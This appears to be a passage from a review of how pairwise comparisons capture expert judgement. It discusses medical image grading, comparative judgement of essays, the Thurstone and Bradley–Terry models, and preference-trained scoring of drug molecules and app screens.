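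These figures support the cut-off argument, but the difference between 0.27 and 0.84 exaggerates the advantage of comparisons. Kappa counts only identical grades as agreement, while a correlation measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together. In the invented example, Dr Ito's and Dr Lund's grades have a kappa of 0.29 but a correlation of 0.41. A ranking also uses several judgements of each photograph, so occasional mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a classification uses only one judgement.

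A fairer test is whether the two methods put the photographs in the same order. They nearly did, with a correlation of 0.92 between the ranking by average grade and the ranking from comparisons. Averaging works well here because the graders' cut-offs differ. If the invented example had two more doctors, with cut-offs at 20 and 60, the number who called each eye diseased would rise from none for A to all four for E. Averaging their yes-or-no grades would then recover the full order. A hospital that already has grades from several specialists may therefore gain little by asking them for comparisons.

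Specialists' rankings of the set of 100 photographs had an average correlation of 0.97 with those of less expert graders, two of whom were not doctors. So ranking these photographs may require less expertise than diagnosing them. People who collect comparisons to capture expert judgement should be aware that high agreement may only mean that the pairs were easy.

Later researchers have largely accepted that plus disease is a continuum. The 2021 international classification describes it as one, according to *Does field of view matter?* (2025). Some researchers have tried to measure it without comparisons. In *SmartPlus* (2025), Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues had four specialists in Iran grade 76 photographs on five levels instead of three. Weighted kappas between specialists were 0.42 to 0.63, and the researchers again attributed the disagreement to different cut-offs. They used the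 average grade as a continuous score and trained a model to predict it from measurements of the vessels. On average, the model's predictions were closer to that score than two of the four specialists' own grades were. A hospital could use such a score to apply the same cut-off to every baby, but somebody would still have to choose the cut-off.

### A pilot on diabetic eye disease

Al-Roubaie (2026), in *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*, tested both methods on 90 photographs of eyes, 10 of them healthy. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and the usual scale has five grades, from no disease to the most advanced form. One junior clinician graded each photograph directly and also chose the more diseased eye in 3,000 pairs, and did both tasks twice. Al-Roubaie then examined how well each method separated healthy from diseased eyes.

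In direct grading, the clinician called all 90 eyes diseased both times, including the 10 healthy ones. With comparisons, all 80 diseased eyes were again classified correctly, as were 8 of the healthy ones in the first round and all 10 in the second. Overall accuracy was 89% for direct grading, and 98% and then 100% for comparisons. The clinician evidently set the threshold for disease too low but could still see that the healthy eyes looked healthier than the others.

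The design favoured comparisons, so this result is weaker evidence for them than it looks. Al-Roubaie used the reference grades to build the pairs and never paired two photographs with the same grade. Exactly 3,000 pairs of these 90 photographs have different grades, so the clinician judged every one of them. Each healthy eye appeared next to all 80 diseased eyes, whereas in direct grading the clinician had only one chance per round to recognise it as healthy. A clinic doesn't know the grades in advance, so it could not build its pairs this way and would also have to compare eyes of similar severity, which are the hardest pairs. Al-Roubaie also doesn't explain how a ranking became a verdict of healthy or diseased, which requires a cut-off that comparisons don't provide.

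The results do not support Al-Roubaie's further conclusion that comparisons were more repeatable. Direct grading gave the same verdict on all 90 eyes in both rounds, while the verdicts from comparisons changed for two. But direct grading was consistently wrong about the healthy eyes, so its repeatability here did not mean it was better. The article does not report how long either task took, but even at five seconds a pair, one round of comparisons would take more than four hours.

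### How teachers' choices become marks

Schools and examination boards have used pairwise comparison on a larger scale, under the name comparative judgement. Teachers pick the better of two pupils' essays, and each essay appears in many pairs, usually with different judges. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores, which the board can convert to marks. Teachers don't award marks themselves, so a lenient teacher cannot favour the pupils whose essays she judges.

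Alastair Pollitt, who introduced the method to British examination boards, argued in 2004 that the boards should stop marking exams altogether. He and his colleagues reported very high reliability, which is the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than error. In a trial with 1,000 primary-school scripts and 54 judges, reliability reached 0.96 after 16 judgements per script. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

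These trials used adaptive comparative judgement, in which the software keeps updating the scores and pairs essays whose current scores are close. Comparing a brilliant essay with a hopeless one adds little information, because the result is predictable. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability figure. The simulations produced values above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

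If judges toss a coin for every pair, some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other lucky essays. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an essay that wins three quarters of its comparisons gets a score of about 1.1 if its opponents score 0, but about 3.1 if they score 2. Pairing essays this way therefore raises the scores of the lucky ones and lowers those of the unlucky ones, and leaves few comparisons between the two groups to correct the error. The scores spread out, and the software counts the spread as real differences in quality.

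Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this on 150 real essays from the GCSE, an English school examination taken at about 16. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. To measure how much adaptive pairing had inflated the reliability, they collected comparisons between every possible pair in a subset of the essays, so the software had no pairs to choose. After they corrected for the inflation, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84. Adaptive pairing may still have had some advantage, but the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the pupils' other results.

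Pollitt answered the early criticism with his own simulations, taking a realistic spread of quality from earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and Vitello objected that this was circular because they suspected that the spread in those studies was inflated. Kimbell (2022), also on the adaptive side, concedes more than Pollitt in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. He accepts that Bramley found a real problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm, but regards it as the kind of flaw that any major innovation has at first. RM, which sells adaptive software, maintains in RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that its results are now "genuinely reliable". Buyers should ask for evidence from judges who did not contribute to the original scores.

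Researchers can get that evidence fairly easily by splitting the judges into two groups at random, computing separate scores from each group's choices and correlating them. Kinnear, Jones and Davies did this for 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025). The median of the usual reliability figure was 0.91, but the median correlation between the two groups was 0.79. Some of this difference arises because each group makes only half the judgements. In one small study with nine novice judges, however, the usual figure was a respectable 0.76 and the correlation between groups was only 0.26.

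Kinnear and colleagues also found that reliability figures averaged 0.92 in adaptive studies and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of judgements. This fits the inflation argument but does not prove it, since the studies differed in other ways.

For non-adaptive pairs, reliability depends mainly on how often each item appears. Verhavert and colleagues concluded from 49 datasets in 2019 that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 20 per item and a reliability of 0.8 or more. Because every comparison involves two items, 20 per item means collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. These figures describe the reliability of the combined scores. Any two teachers might still often disagree on a pair, because averaging can produce a stable ranking from quite noisy choices.

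### Marks and comparisons for the same essays

Teachers' marks can also become more reliable if several teachers mark each essay. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, therefore asked whether comparisons have any advantage beyond combining many judgements. They used the same 150 GCSE essays, which 17 examiners had also marked in the ordinary way. They judged each set of scores by how well it correlated with the pupils' English Language coursework marks and English Literature results. Some scores used marks adjusted for each examiner's average and spread, which removes differences in strictness.

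| How the essays got their scores | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
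| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons did better than a single raw mark, as Steedle and Ferrara had also found in 2016. But adjusting the single marks for each examiner's strictness removed the whole advantage of adaptive comparisons and almost half the advantage of random ones, as we would expect from the cut-off argument. Comparisons avoid the problem of examiners differing in strictness, but adjusting the marks also corrects it when each examiner has marked enough essays. Two marks per essay did about as well as comparisons and took roughly 14 minutes instead of 24.

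Benton and Gallacher then tested whether seeing two essays side by side improves the judgement itself. For every pair in the random comparisons, they replaced the judge's choice with the essay that one examiner had marked higher, or with a random choice if the marks were equal. The scores from these artificial comparisons had correlations of 0.56 and 0.65, about the same as the scores from the real comparisons. The benefit therefore came from using a model to combine many judgements, not from the act of comparing.

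Differences of a few hundredths may be chance, since there were results for only 121 to 128 pupils. The software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per pair, but the 7 minutes per mark is less certain because it is an estimate from a questionnaire. The judges who made the comparisons had also marked this exam paper before and the 17 examiners had not, which if anything put marking at a disadvantage.

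### What comparisons cost

Each comparison is quick, but scoring one item takes many of them. At 20 comparisons per essay, 100 essays require 1,000 comparisons, since each comparison covers two essays. At 3.5 minutes each, that takes about 58 hours, while marking every essay twice takes about 23. Benton and Gallacher mention a report of teachers who compared GCSE essays in 23 seconds on average, which would cut the 58 hours to about six. They point out that, for essays as long as those in their study, this would mean reading almost 3,000 words a minute. Pairs of photographs or molecules take less time to look at, so the total time there depends more on how many comparisons a specialist will put up with.

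Comparisons also provide no absolute standard. To supply one, a board can mix in essays it has already graded and see where they fall in the ranking. A hospital could do the same with photographs whose diagnosis is established. Somebody has to grade these reference items directly, which brings back the old disagreement about cut-offs, but a panel can discuss a dozen items more thoroughly than a thousand.

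Most studies don't let judges declare a tie, let alone say that both items are unacceptable. That last answer would have suited the "plague vs. cholera" pairs at Novartis. Researchers can add a "neither is acceptable" button or ask about acceptability separately. Each judge will apply a personal cut-off for what is acceptable, so these answers are best recorded separately from the choices.

Direct scoring is better when a decision depends on a fixed standard that the graders share. It also ranks items at least as well as comparisons do when several people score each item, or when each person scores enough items for researchers to correct for how strict that person is. Comparisons are more useful when the available grades are coarse, as with plus disease, and there are too few graders to average out differences in their cut-offs.

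The examiners in the essay study had a detailed mark scheme, which a chemist choosing between molecules does not, so the study leaves open whether its findings apply to unarticulated judgements. Benton and Gallacher suggest that asking judges for a quick intuitive score from 1 to 10, then correcting it statistically, might give equally useful results in a fraction of the time, but they did not test this. A company planning to collect thousands of comparisons could first try both methods on a hundred items, with the same professionals and the same number of hours for each.

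## How do choices between pairs become a score for work nobody has compared?

Making twenty comparisons per item is practical for a hundred essays, but not for the 1.8 million molecules from which Choung and colleagues drew their pairs. That would have required about 18 million choices, and the Novartis chemists made just over 5,000. Scoring the whole pool from so few choices requires two assumptions. The first is that every molecule has a position on a single scale, so choices between A and B and between B and C also provide evidence about A and C. The second is that molecules with similar features have similar positions, so a program can score a molecule that no chemist has seen.

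### Thurstone's model of a judgement

The idea of a single scale goes back to 1927, when Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, tried to explain why people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several days will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes on a judge varies. These impressions form a bell curve, or normal distribution, along a scale of excellence, and the centre of the curve is the sample's scale value. In each comparison, the judge receives one impression of each sample and picks the sample with the better one. If the two curves overlap, she will sometimes pick the sample with the lower scale value.

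How often she does so shows how far apart the curves are. Thurstone's law states this as

*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>12</sub> √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>)

- *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the scale values of the two items.
- *x*<sub>12</sub> is the share of choices that went to item 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52 and 80% gives 0.84.
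- *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the impressions that each item makes. Thurstone called them discriminal dispersions.
- *r* is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison. A judge in a generous mood sees both items as better than usual, which makes *r* positive. If a fine item makes its neighbour look worse, *r* is negative.

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If *r* could differ for every pair, each new pair would add an unknown and nobody could solve the equations. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that every item has the same dispersion, which becomes the unit of measurement. The law then reduces to *S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub> = 1.41 *x*<sub>12</sub>.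 Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

Equal dispersion is a substantial assumption for professional work. Suppose a chemist's impression of an unfamiliar molecule varies twice as much as her impression of a familiar one. If she prefers one of them 70% of the time, the true gap in quality between them is 1.17, but Case V gives 0.74. Case V underestimates the gap because it doesn't account for her greater uncertainty about the unfamiliar molecule.

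The law originally described one person who judges each pair many times. Applying it to a group whose members each judge a pair once requires assuming that the group's impressions also form a normal curve. Thurstone thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Some of the Novartis chemists in the 2012 study had opposite tastes in ring systems, so their group may have been split in this way.

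### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model rests on the same idea but replaces the normal curve with a slightly different one, the logistic curve, which makes the arithmetic easier. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form, each item *i* has a positive number π<sub>*i*</sub>, its worth, and

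P(*i* chosen over *j*) = π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>)

An item with three times the worth of its rival therefore wins three times out of four. The latent score *s<sub>i</sub>* is the natural logarithm of π<sub>*i*</sub>. If *p* is the probability that *i* beats *j*, the formula becomes

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so we can calculate a score gap from a share of choices. Suppose chemists prefer molecule A to molecule B in 7 of 10 choices and B to C in 8 of 10. The gap between A and B is ln(7/3) = 0.85, and the gap between B and C is ln(8/2) = 1.39. If we set C's score to 0, B's is 1.39 and A's is about 2.23. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that chemists would prefer A in 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.23</sup>), or about 90%, of choices. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since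 7/3 × 8/2 is about 9.3 to 1, or about 90%.

Thurstone's Case V gives gaps of 0.74 and 1.19 for the same choices and predicts 91%. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually produce very similar results, so which one to use is mostly a matter of convenience.

The prediction is less precise than "about 90%" suggests. With only ten choices per pair, each gap could be much larger or smaller than estimated, and the two errors add up. The approximate 95% range for A's chance of beating C is 54% to 99%. The data suggest that A is probably better than C, but give only a rough idea of how much better.

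### When no scores fit

Suppose the chemists do compare A with C, and C wins 6 of the 10 choices. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The formula would also fail if A won 6 of the 10 choices. The order would then be consistent, but the odds in A's favour would be 1.5 to 1 instead of the predicted 9.3 to 1.

A program will still return scores for the cyclic data. It finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the only results it needs are each item's total wins. A and B have 11 wins each and C has 8, so A and B get the same score and C's is 0.41 lower.

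| Pair | Observed share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 70% | 50% |
| B chosen over C | 80% | 60% |
| A chosen over C | 40% | 60% |

Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the scores don't show it. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the predicted shares with the observed ones. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a misfit this large would occur by chance in only about 2 or 3% of such sets of 30 choices. But twenty molecules contain 1,140 groups of three, so a few cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) are no cause for alarm unless there are more than chance would produce.

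Even a careful chemist can produce a cycle. If a different property stands out in each pair, she may prefer A to B because it is more soluble, B to C because it is easier to make, and C to A because it looks less toxic. Cycles can also appear when researchers add up the votes of chemists who are each consistent. In both cases, the data contain real preferences that a single score per molecule cannot represent.

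Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, with enough data, the fitting procedure finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the true ones. The average covers the pairs that people compared, and pairs compared more often count for more. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

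When the model is false, the ranking can therefore depend on how often the researchers showed each pair. Suppose they collect 100 choices between A and C, of which C wins 60, and keep the ten choices for each of the other pairs. The observed percentages are unchanged, but the best-fitting scores are now 0.35 for B, 0.29 for C and 0 for A, which moves A from joint first to last. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the extra comparisons would make the scores more precise but would not systematically change the order.

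Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on artificial data, using choice probabilities that no scores could reproduce exactly but for which they knew the closest scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When scores could reproduce the probabilities, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The fitted scores approached the closest scores about equally well in both cases. Collecting more comparisons therefore makes the scores more stable but does not remove the errors that come from using the wrong model.

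The way a team builds its pairs can affect whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds if the preferred and rejected items are drawn independently from two separate sources. It may not hold if somebody makes the preferred item by editing the rejected one, as when a designer improves a layout and the company records the new version as the winner. A team with such pairs has good reason to check the model's predictions.

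### Why the comparisons must link all the items

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers can set it by giving one item a score of 0. The size of the unit depends on how consistent the judges are. If the chemists are tired and choose A over B in only 6 of 10 comparisons, the gap between the same two molecules falls from 0.85 to 0.41. A gap of 1 in one study may therefore not mean the same as a gap of 1 in another.

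Suppose a separate team compares molecules D and E, and chooses D 7 times out of 10. D's score is 0.85 above E's, but both could be far above A or far below C. Somebody has to compare D or E with A, B or C before all five can go on one scale.

A chain of comparisons is still not enough if one side always wins. If A beats B in all ten choices, the data become more probable the further apart the two scores are, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that rules this out, which Ford stated in 1957. However we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Programs often add a small penalty for extreme scores, which keeps the gap finite but makes its size depend on the penalty as well as the choices.

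Links can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose a hundred essays from one school and a hundred from another are linked only by ten choices between the same two essays, one from each school. The order within each school may be very precise, but the estimated difference between the schools depends on those ten choices. Pukdee and colleagues call the strength of such links connectivity and prove that higher connectivity lowers the upper limit on the error in the scores. They also show that the size of the true gaps between items matters, since a small error can reverse the order of two items that are nearly equal.

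To test the idea, researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset of choices between two written answers. They then tested all four on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. Two models trained mostly on comparisons about safety chose correctly 74.0% and 74.8% of the time. A model trained on a dataset with better connectivity to the test pairs reached 78.4%, even though its score gaps were smaller. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the test does not measure how well any of the four would predict people's choices. The results suggest that a company should collect pairs similar to those it will later need to judge, even if other pairs are easier to obtain.

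### From one score per item to a function of its features

So far, every item has had its own score, and an item that nobody compared has none. To score new items, researchers replace these separate numbers with a function that calculates a score from an item's features. The simplest function is a weighted sum. Suppose a program has learned this rule from chemists' choices:

score = 0.4 × (number of nitrogen-containing rings) − 0.6 × (number of long flexible chains)

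A new molecule with two such rings and one chain scores 0.2, and another with one ring and no chain scores 0.4. The rule predicts that chemists would choose the one without the chain about 55% of the time, although nobody has seen either. But it gives any two molecules with the same counts the same score, even if they differ in other ways. It is also unreliable for features that rarely differed between the molecules in the training pairs.

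Choung and colleagues used a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and named the software MolSkill. A neural network can represent combinations, such as a group that chemists accept only next to another group. MolSkill computes a single score from a list of calculated properties and a molecular fingerprint, which here consists of 2,048 numbers that count small substructures.

For each training pair, the program scores both molecules with the same network and subtracts one score from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into a probability that the chemist prefers the first molecule, which the program compares with the chemist's actual choice. It then adjusts the network to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. The adjustment is larger when the predicted probability of the chemist's choice was lower. It is proportional to 0.1 if the winner had a predicted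 90% chance, and to 0.9 if the winner had only a 10% chance. Because the same network scores all molecules, each adjustment also changes the scores of molecules with similar features. A very small penalty on large scores keeps them centred near zero.

Choung and colleagues considered a simpler method of counting how often chemists preferred each molecule and training a model to predict that count. But this would have required each molecule to appear in many comparisons. With a network, most molecules can appear just once, so the same number of choices can cover a much wider range of chemistry.

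A team that has collected few choices can also start from a model that has already learned something related. *FSscore* (2023) describes a model that scores how easily chemists could make a molecule. The researchers first train it on pairs derived from a large collection of chemical reactions. Chemists then adjust it to the type of molecule they work with by labelling a fairly small number of pairs.

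### How Novartis collected the choices

The 35 chemists came from several Novartis sites and differed in seniority and speciality. Choung and colleagues asked them to imagine an early stage of a project to develop an ordinary small-molecule drug taken by mouth. A computer search has produced many candidates, and the chemist must choose which of two molecules to follow up. The question was otherwise deliberately vague, so a chemist could consider ease of synthesis on one pair and general resemblance to a drug on the next.

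Two preliminary rounds, one with nine chemists and the other with fourteen, tested whether the answers contained anything to learn. Within each round, everyone judged the same 200 pairs, then judged 20 of them again in a different order and with the screen positions reshuffled. These rounds gave the kappas mentioned earlier, which were 0.40 and 0.32 for agreement between chemists and about 0.6 for chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers. Individual chemists' self-agreement ranged from 0.16 to 1, although 20 repeated pairs are too few to measure one person precisely.

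A self-agreement kappa of 0.6 means repeating about 80% of choices if chance agreement is 50%. The article also reports raw percentages of repeated choices, which are higher, at 79 to 100%. They fit the reported kappas only if chance agreement was about 75%, which is hard to explain for a choice between two shuffled molecules, so the kappas are probably safer to rely on.

After these rounds, the researchers stopped giving the same pair to several people. They collected over 5,000 further choices in batches of 1,000, using the model to help select the pairs. For the first batch, they grouped the molecules into 1,000 clusters by structure and paired molecules from different clusters. Before each later batch, they drew many random pairs and ranked them by the model's uncertainty about the difference between the two molecules' scores. They still allowed at most one comparison between any two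 clusters per batch, so that the questions did not all concern the same small area of chemistry.

They measured this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The program switches off a random fifth of the network's units, predicts the gap, and repeats this 100 times with different units switched off. The variance of the 100 predictions measures the uncertainty. Suppose the predicted gap always falls between −0.1 and 0.1 for one pair, but ranges from −3 to 3 for another. The average predicted chance that chemists would prefer the first molecule may be 50% for both pairs. In the narrow range, the model consistently rates the two molecules about equally, so another choice would add little. A chemist's choice is more informative for the other pair, because the predictions disagree about which molecule chemists would prefer.

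The adaptive software for marking essays, by contrast, pairs essays whose current scores are close, and this inflated its reliability figures. The selection method at Novartis does not create the same problem, because the researchers tested the model on choices it had not been trained on. But they do not report a comparison with randomly selected pairs, so we do not know how many choices the method saved.

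### How well MolSkill predicts choices

Choung and colleagues measured the predictions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ROC score from the fragment study applied to pairs. It compares a random pair in which the chemist chose the left molecule with a random pair in which she chose the right one. The score is the probability that the model gives the left molecule a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second, so guessing again gives 0.5. AUROC differs from pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model picks the chemist's choice.

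The researchers split the choices into fifths and tested the model on each fifth after training it on the other four. The AUROC rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 choices to above 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising at the end, so more data might have helped. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, because each batch added pairs that the model had found uncertain. On the choices from the preliminary rounds, which served as a fixed test, the AUROC improved over the first three batches and then stayed at about 0.75.

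Choung and colleagues suggest that the model's performance levelled off because the preliminary rounds contained few pairs. Disagreement between the chemists may be another reason. With chance agreement at 50%, kappas of 0.32 and 0.40 mean that two chemists agree on 66% and 70% of pairs. Even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would then correctly predict at most about 78 to 82% of individual choices. These percentages are not AUROC values, but they suggest that an AUROC of 0.75 may be closer to the best possible result than it seems.

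To see which structures scored well or badly, the researchers also cut the training molecules into fragments and gave each fragment the average score of the molecules that contained it. Long carbon chains, thioureas and phenols were among the worst fragments, while pyrimidines, pyrazines and sulfones, all common in modern drugs, were among the best. Most medicinal chemists would probably find these rankings familiar. The score also identified unattractive molecules that Novartis's written filters had let through. The researchers describe four of them as too complex, too flexible or having an odd distribution of features, but say this is their subjective opinion.

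### Weak points in the MolSkill evidence

Choung and colleagues treated the 35 chemists as one source of answers, a "single labelling oracle". They justified this by the moderate agreement in the preliminary rounds, but a kappa of 0.32 to 0.40 leaves room for real differences in taste. If one chemist dislikes a ring that another likes, the model can only learn something in between. No two chemists judged the same pair in the main study, so its data cannot show which pairs they would have disagreed on.

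The claim that MolSkill captures something new also needs some qualification. No standard property that the researchers checked had a correlation above 0.4 with the score, and they conclude that it offers an "orthogonal", or independent, perspective. But correlations of up to 0.4 show only that no single property could replace the score, not that it is independent of them. The network's input also includes the calculated properties, so the score may well be a combination of them.

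The researchers also compared MolSkill with QED, a widely used formula for how drug-like a molecule is. They tested how well each separated approved drugs and other well-studied compounds from molecules in the GDB databases, which a program had generated by systematically combining atoms. MolSkill separated the groups clearly, while QED did poorly. But the drugs and well-studied compounds were much larger than the GDB molecules, and QED tends to score large molecules low. When the researchers left out the larger molecules, QED also separated the groups well. For approved drugs with about 17 heavy atoms, both methods were close to guessing, though MolSkill still had an advantage for molecules with more than 30. The original result therefore partly reflects size and does not show that chemists' choices define drug-likeness better than QED does.

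Choung and colleagues say their design produced higher agreement than earlier studies, and partly credit the use of pairs, which avoids anchoring. But the comparison was not controlled. In the earlier *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, chemists picked fragments from long lists, and the researchers measured agreement by the overlap between selections. The molecules, the task and the measure all differed, and any of them could explain the higher agreement.

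The most important gap is that nobody checked the scores against the outcome of a drug project. We do not know whether molecules that MolSkill ranks highly are easier to make, safer or more likely to reach patients than those it ranks low. The QED test comes closest because it included approved drugs, but it compared them with computer-generated molecules, most of which no chemist would have considered. A project team usually has to choose among several plausible candidates, which is much harder.

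People nonetheless use the score as a substitute for expert judgement. According to Choung and colleagues, Novartis projects use it to filter molecules without anyone looking at each one. *E-GuARD* uses it to choose which computer-generated molecules to add to the training data for a model that detects compounds that interfere with laboratory tests. Any mistaken preference in MolSkill could influence that model too. When Choung and colleagues had a program design molecules for the best possible score, it produced odd or invalid structures unless they stopped it near the limit of the scores seen in the data. This is an example of overoptimisation.

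### Comparing trade-offs to steer a search

MolSkill gives a molecule the same score whatever disease the project targets. But a drug for a brain disorder has to enter the brain, and chemists may accept one that binds more weakly if it gets in more easily. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) presents CheapVS, which learns from a chemist's comparisons how to make such trade-offs for a particular project.

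The program searches a library of 100,000 molecules for those likely to work against a given protein. An important property is binding affinity, or how strongly a molecule attaches to the protein. The program estimates it by docking, a simulation of how the two fit together, which can be too slow to run on the whole library. The search therefore proceeds in rounds:

1. The program docks a random 1% of the library.
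2. A chemist compares 200 pairs of promising molecules and sees the structure and properties of each.
3. The program learns from these choices how much the chemist values any combination of properties. For this it uses a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. A separate model estimates the affinity of molecules that the program has not docked yet.
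5. The program mostly picks the molecules with the highest predicted value, adds some at random, docks another 0.5% of the library, and returns to the comparisons.

After ten such additions, the program had docked 6% of the library, and the chemist had compared 2,200 pairs in about 10 hours, or one every 16 seconds.

The researchers tried this on two proteins. For EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, the model used affinity, molecular weight, lipophilicity and predicted half-life in the body. For DRD2, the dopamine receptor that Nahal and colleagues also used, the properties were affinity, molecular weight, polar surface area, predicted liver damage and predicted ability to enter the brain. The researchers then counted how many known drugs and late-stage candidates the search had found.

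For EGFR, it found up to 16 of 37 (about 43%), while the best search by affinity alone found 22%. For DRD2, it found more than 60% of 58, while the search by affinity alone found none.

In a test with 1,200 pairs for EGFR, the Gaussian process correctly predicted the chemist's choice on about 80% of the pairs it had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.90. This is higher than MolSkill's AUROC, but the task was easier because the model only had to learn how one chemist weighed four properties shown on the screen. The researchers also fitted simpler models to test whether trade-offs mattered. One that treated each property separately predicted 61% of the choices, and one that allowed combinations of up to four properties predicted 74%. The results varied considerably between random splits of the data, but they suggest that the value this chemist placed on one property depended on the others.

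The search results are weaker evidence for the chemist's contribution. CheapVS used several properties, while the search it was compared with used only affinity, so its advantage could come from the extra properties, the chemist's preferences, or both. Docking also tends to favour large molecules, so a fixed rule that penalised weight might have found some of the same drugs without a chemist.

The chemist may also have recognised some of the known drugs from their structures. The model did not learn from the structures directly, but choosing a familiar drug would still have taught it to prefer molecules with similar properties. Only one chemist took part, and the researchers ran the experiment twice for EGFR and once for DRD2. To find out how much the comparisons themselves helped, they would have to repeat the search using a standard formula to combine the same properties, and hide the structures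 from the chemist.

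## Whose judgement is learned when professionals disagree?

Choung and colleagues fitted one score to the judgements of 35 chemists who often disagreed, while CheapVS learned from a single chemist. Which approach is better depends partly on why professionals disagree. A shared score may suit few of them if their tastes differ, but if they are merely unsure, combining their answers cancels out some of the error. Some evidence on why professionals disagree comes from twenty designers who all judged the same pairs.

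### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, to compare mobile app screens. The AI models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions. For each description, every designer judged all six pairs of screens, rating one screen in each pair "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not declare a tie.

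On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.248, lower than the kappas of 0.32 and 0.40 between the Novartis chemists. The designers agreed even less about how strong a preference was. One used "much better" for a single pair, and another used it for 562 of the 600. When the strength has to match as well, agreement falls to 38.6% and kappa to 0.114. Like the eye specialists, the designers seem to have personal cut-offs, so one designer's "much better" may mean no more than another's "better".

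Agreement also varied with the type of screen, from 72% for forms to only 54 to 57% for login pages, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms. Designers used "much better" more often for the types of screen they agreed on more.

To find out why they disagreed, the researchers returned to the 106 pairs that had split the designers most evenly. Thirteen designers saw their earlier choices again and wrote a short reason for each. GPT-5 sorted the 1,378 reasons into six themes. The most common was a clean, readable layout, followed by obvious main buttons, a modern and polished look, colour and contrast, clearly organised sections, and icons that are easy to understand. GPT-5 also described four trade-offs on which the designers took opposite sides:

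- a calm screen with few options, or more information in one view
- a light, neutral style, or a darker or more colourful one
- large photos and illustrations, or a plain layout that keeps attention on the task
- one prominent button, or more features within easy reach

These reasons, like the chemists' questionnaire answers, may not have determined the choices. Some designers could say little more than that one screen looked "nicer".

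### Personal and pooled models of the designers

The researchers then tested whether a model predicts a designer's choices better if it learns only from that designer. They started with UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots, and trained a personal version on each designer's 360 choices and a pooled version on everyone's choices. They tested both versions on 120 other pairs per designer.

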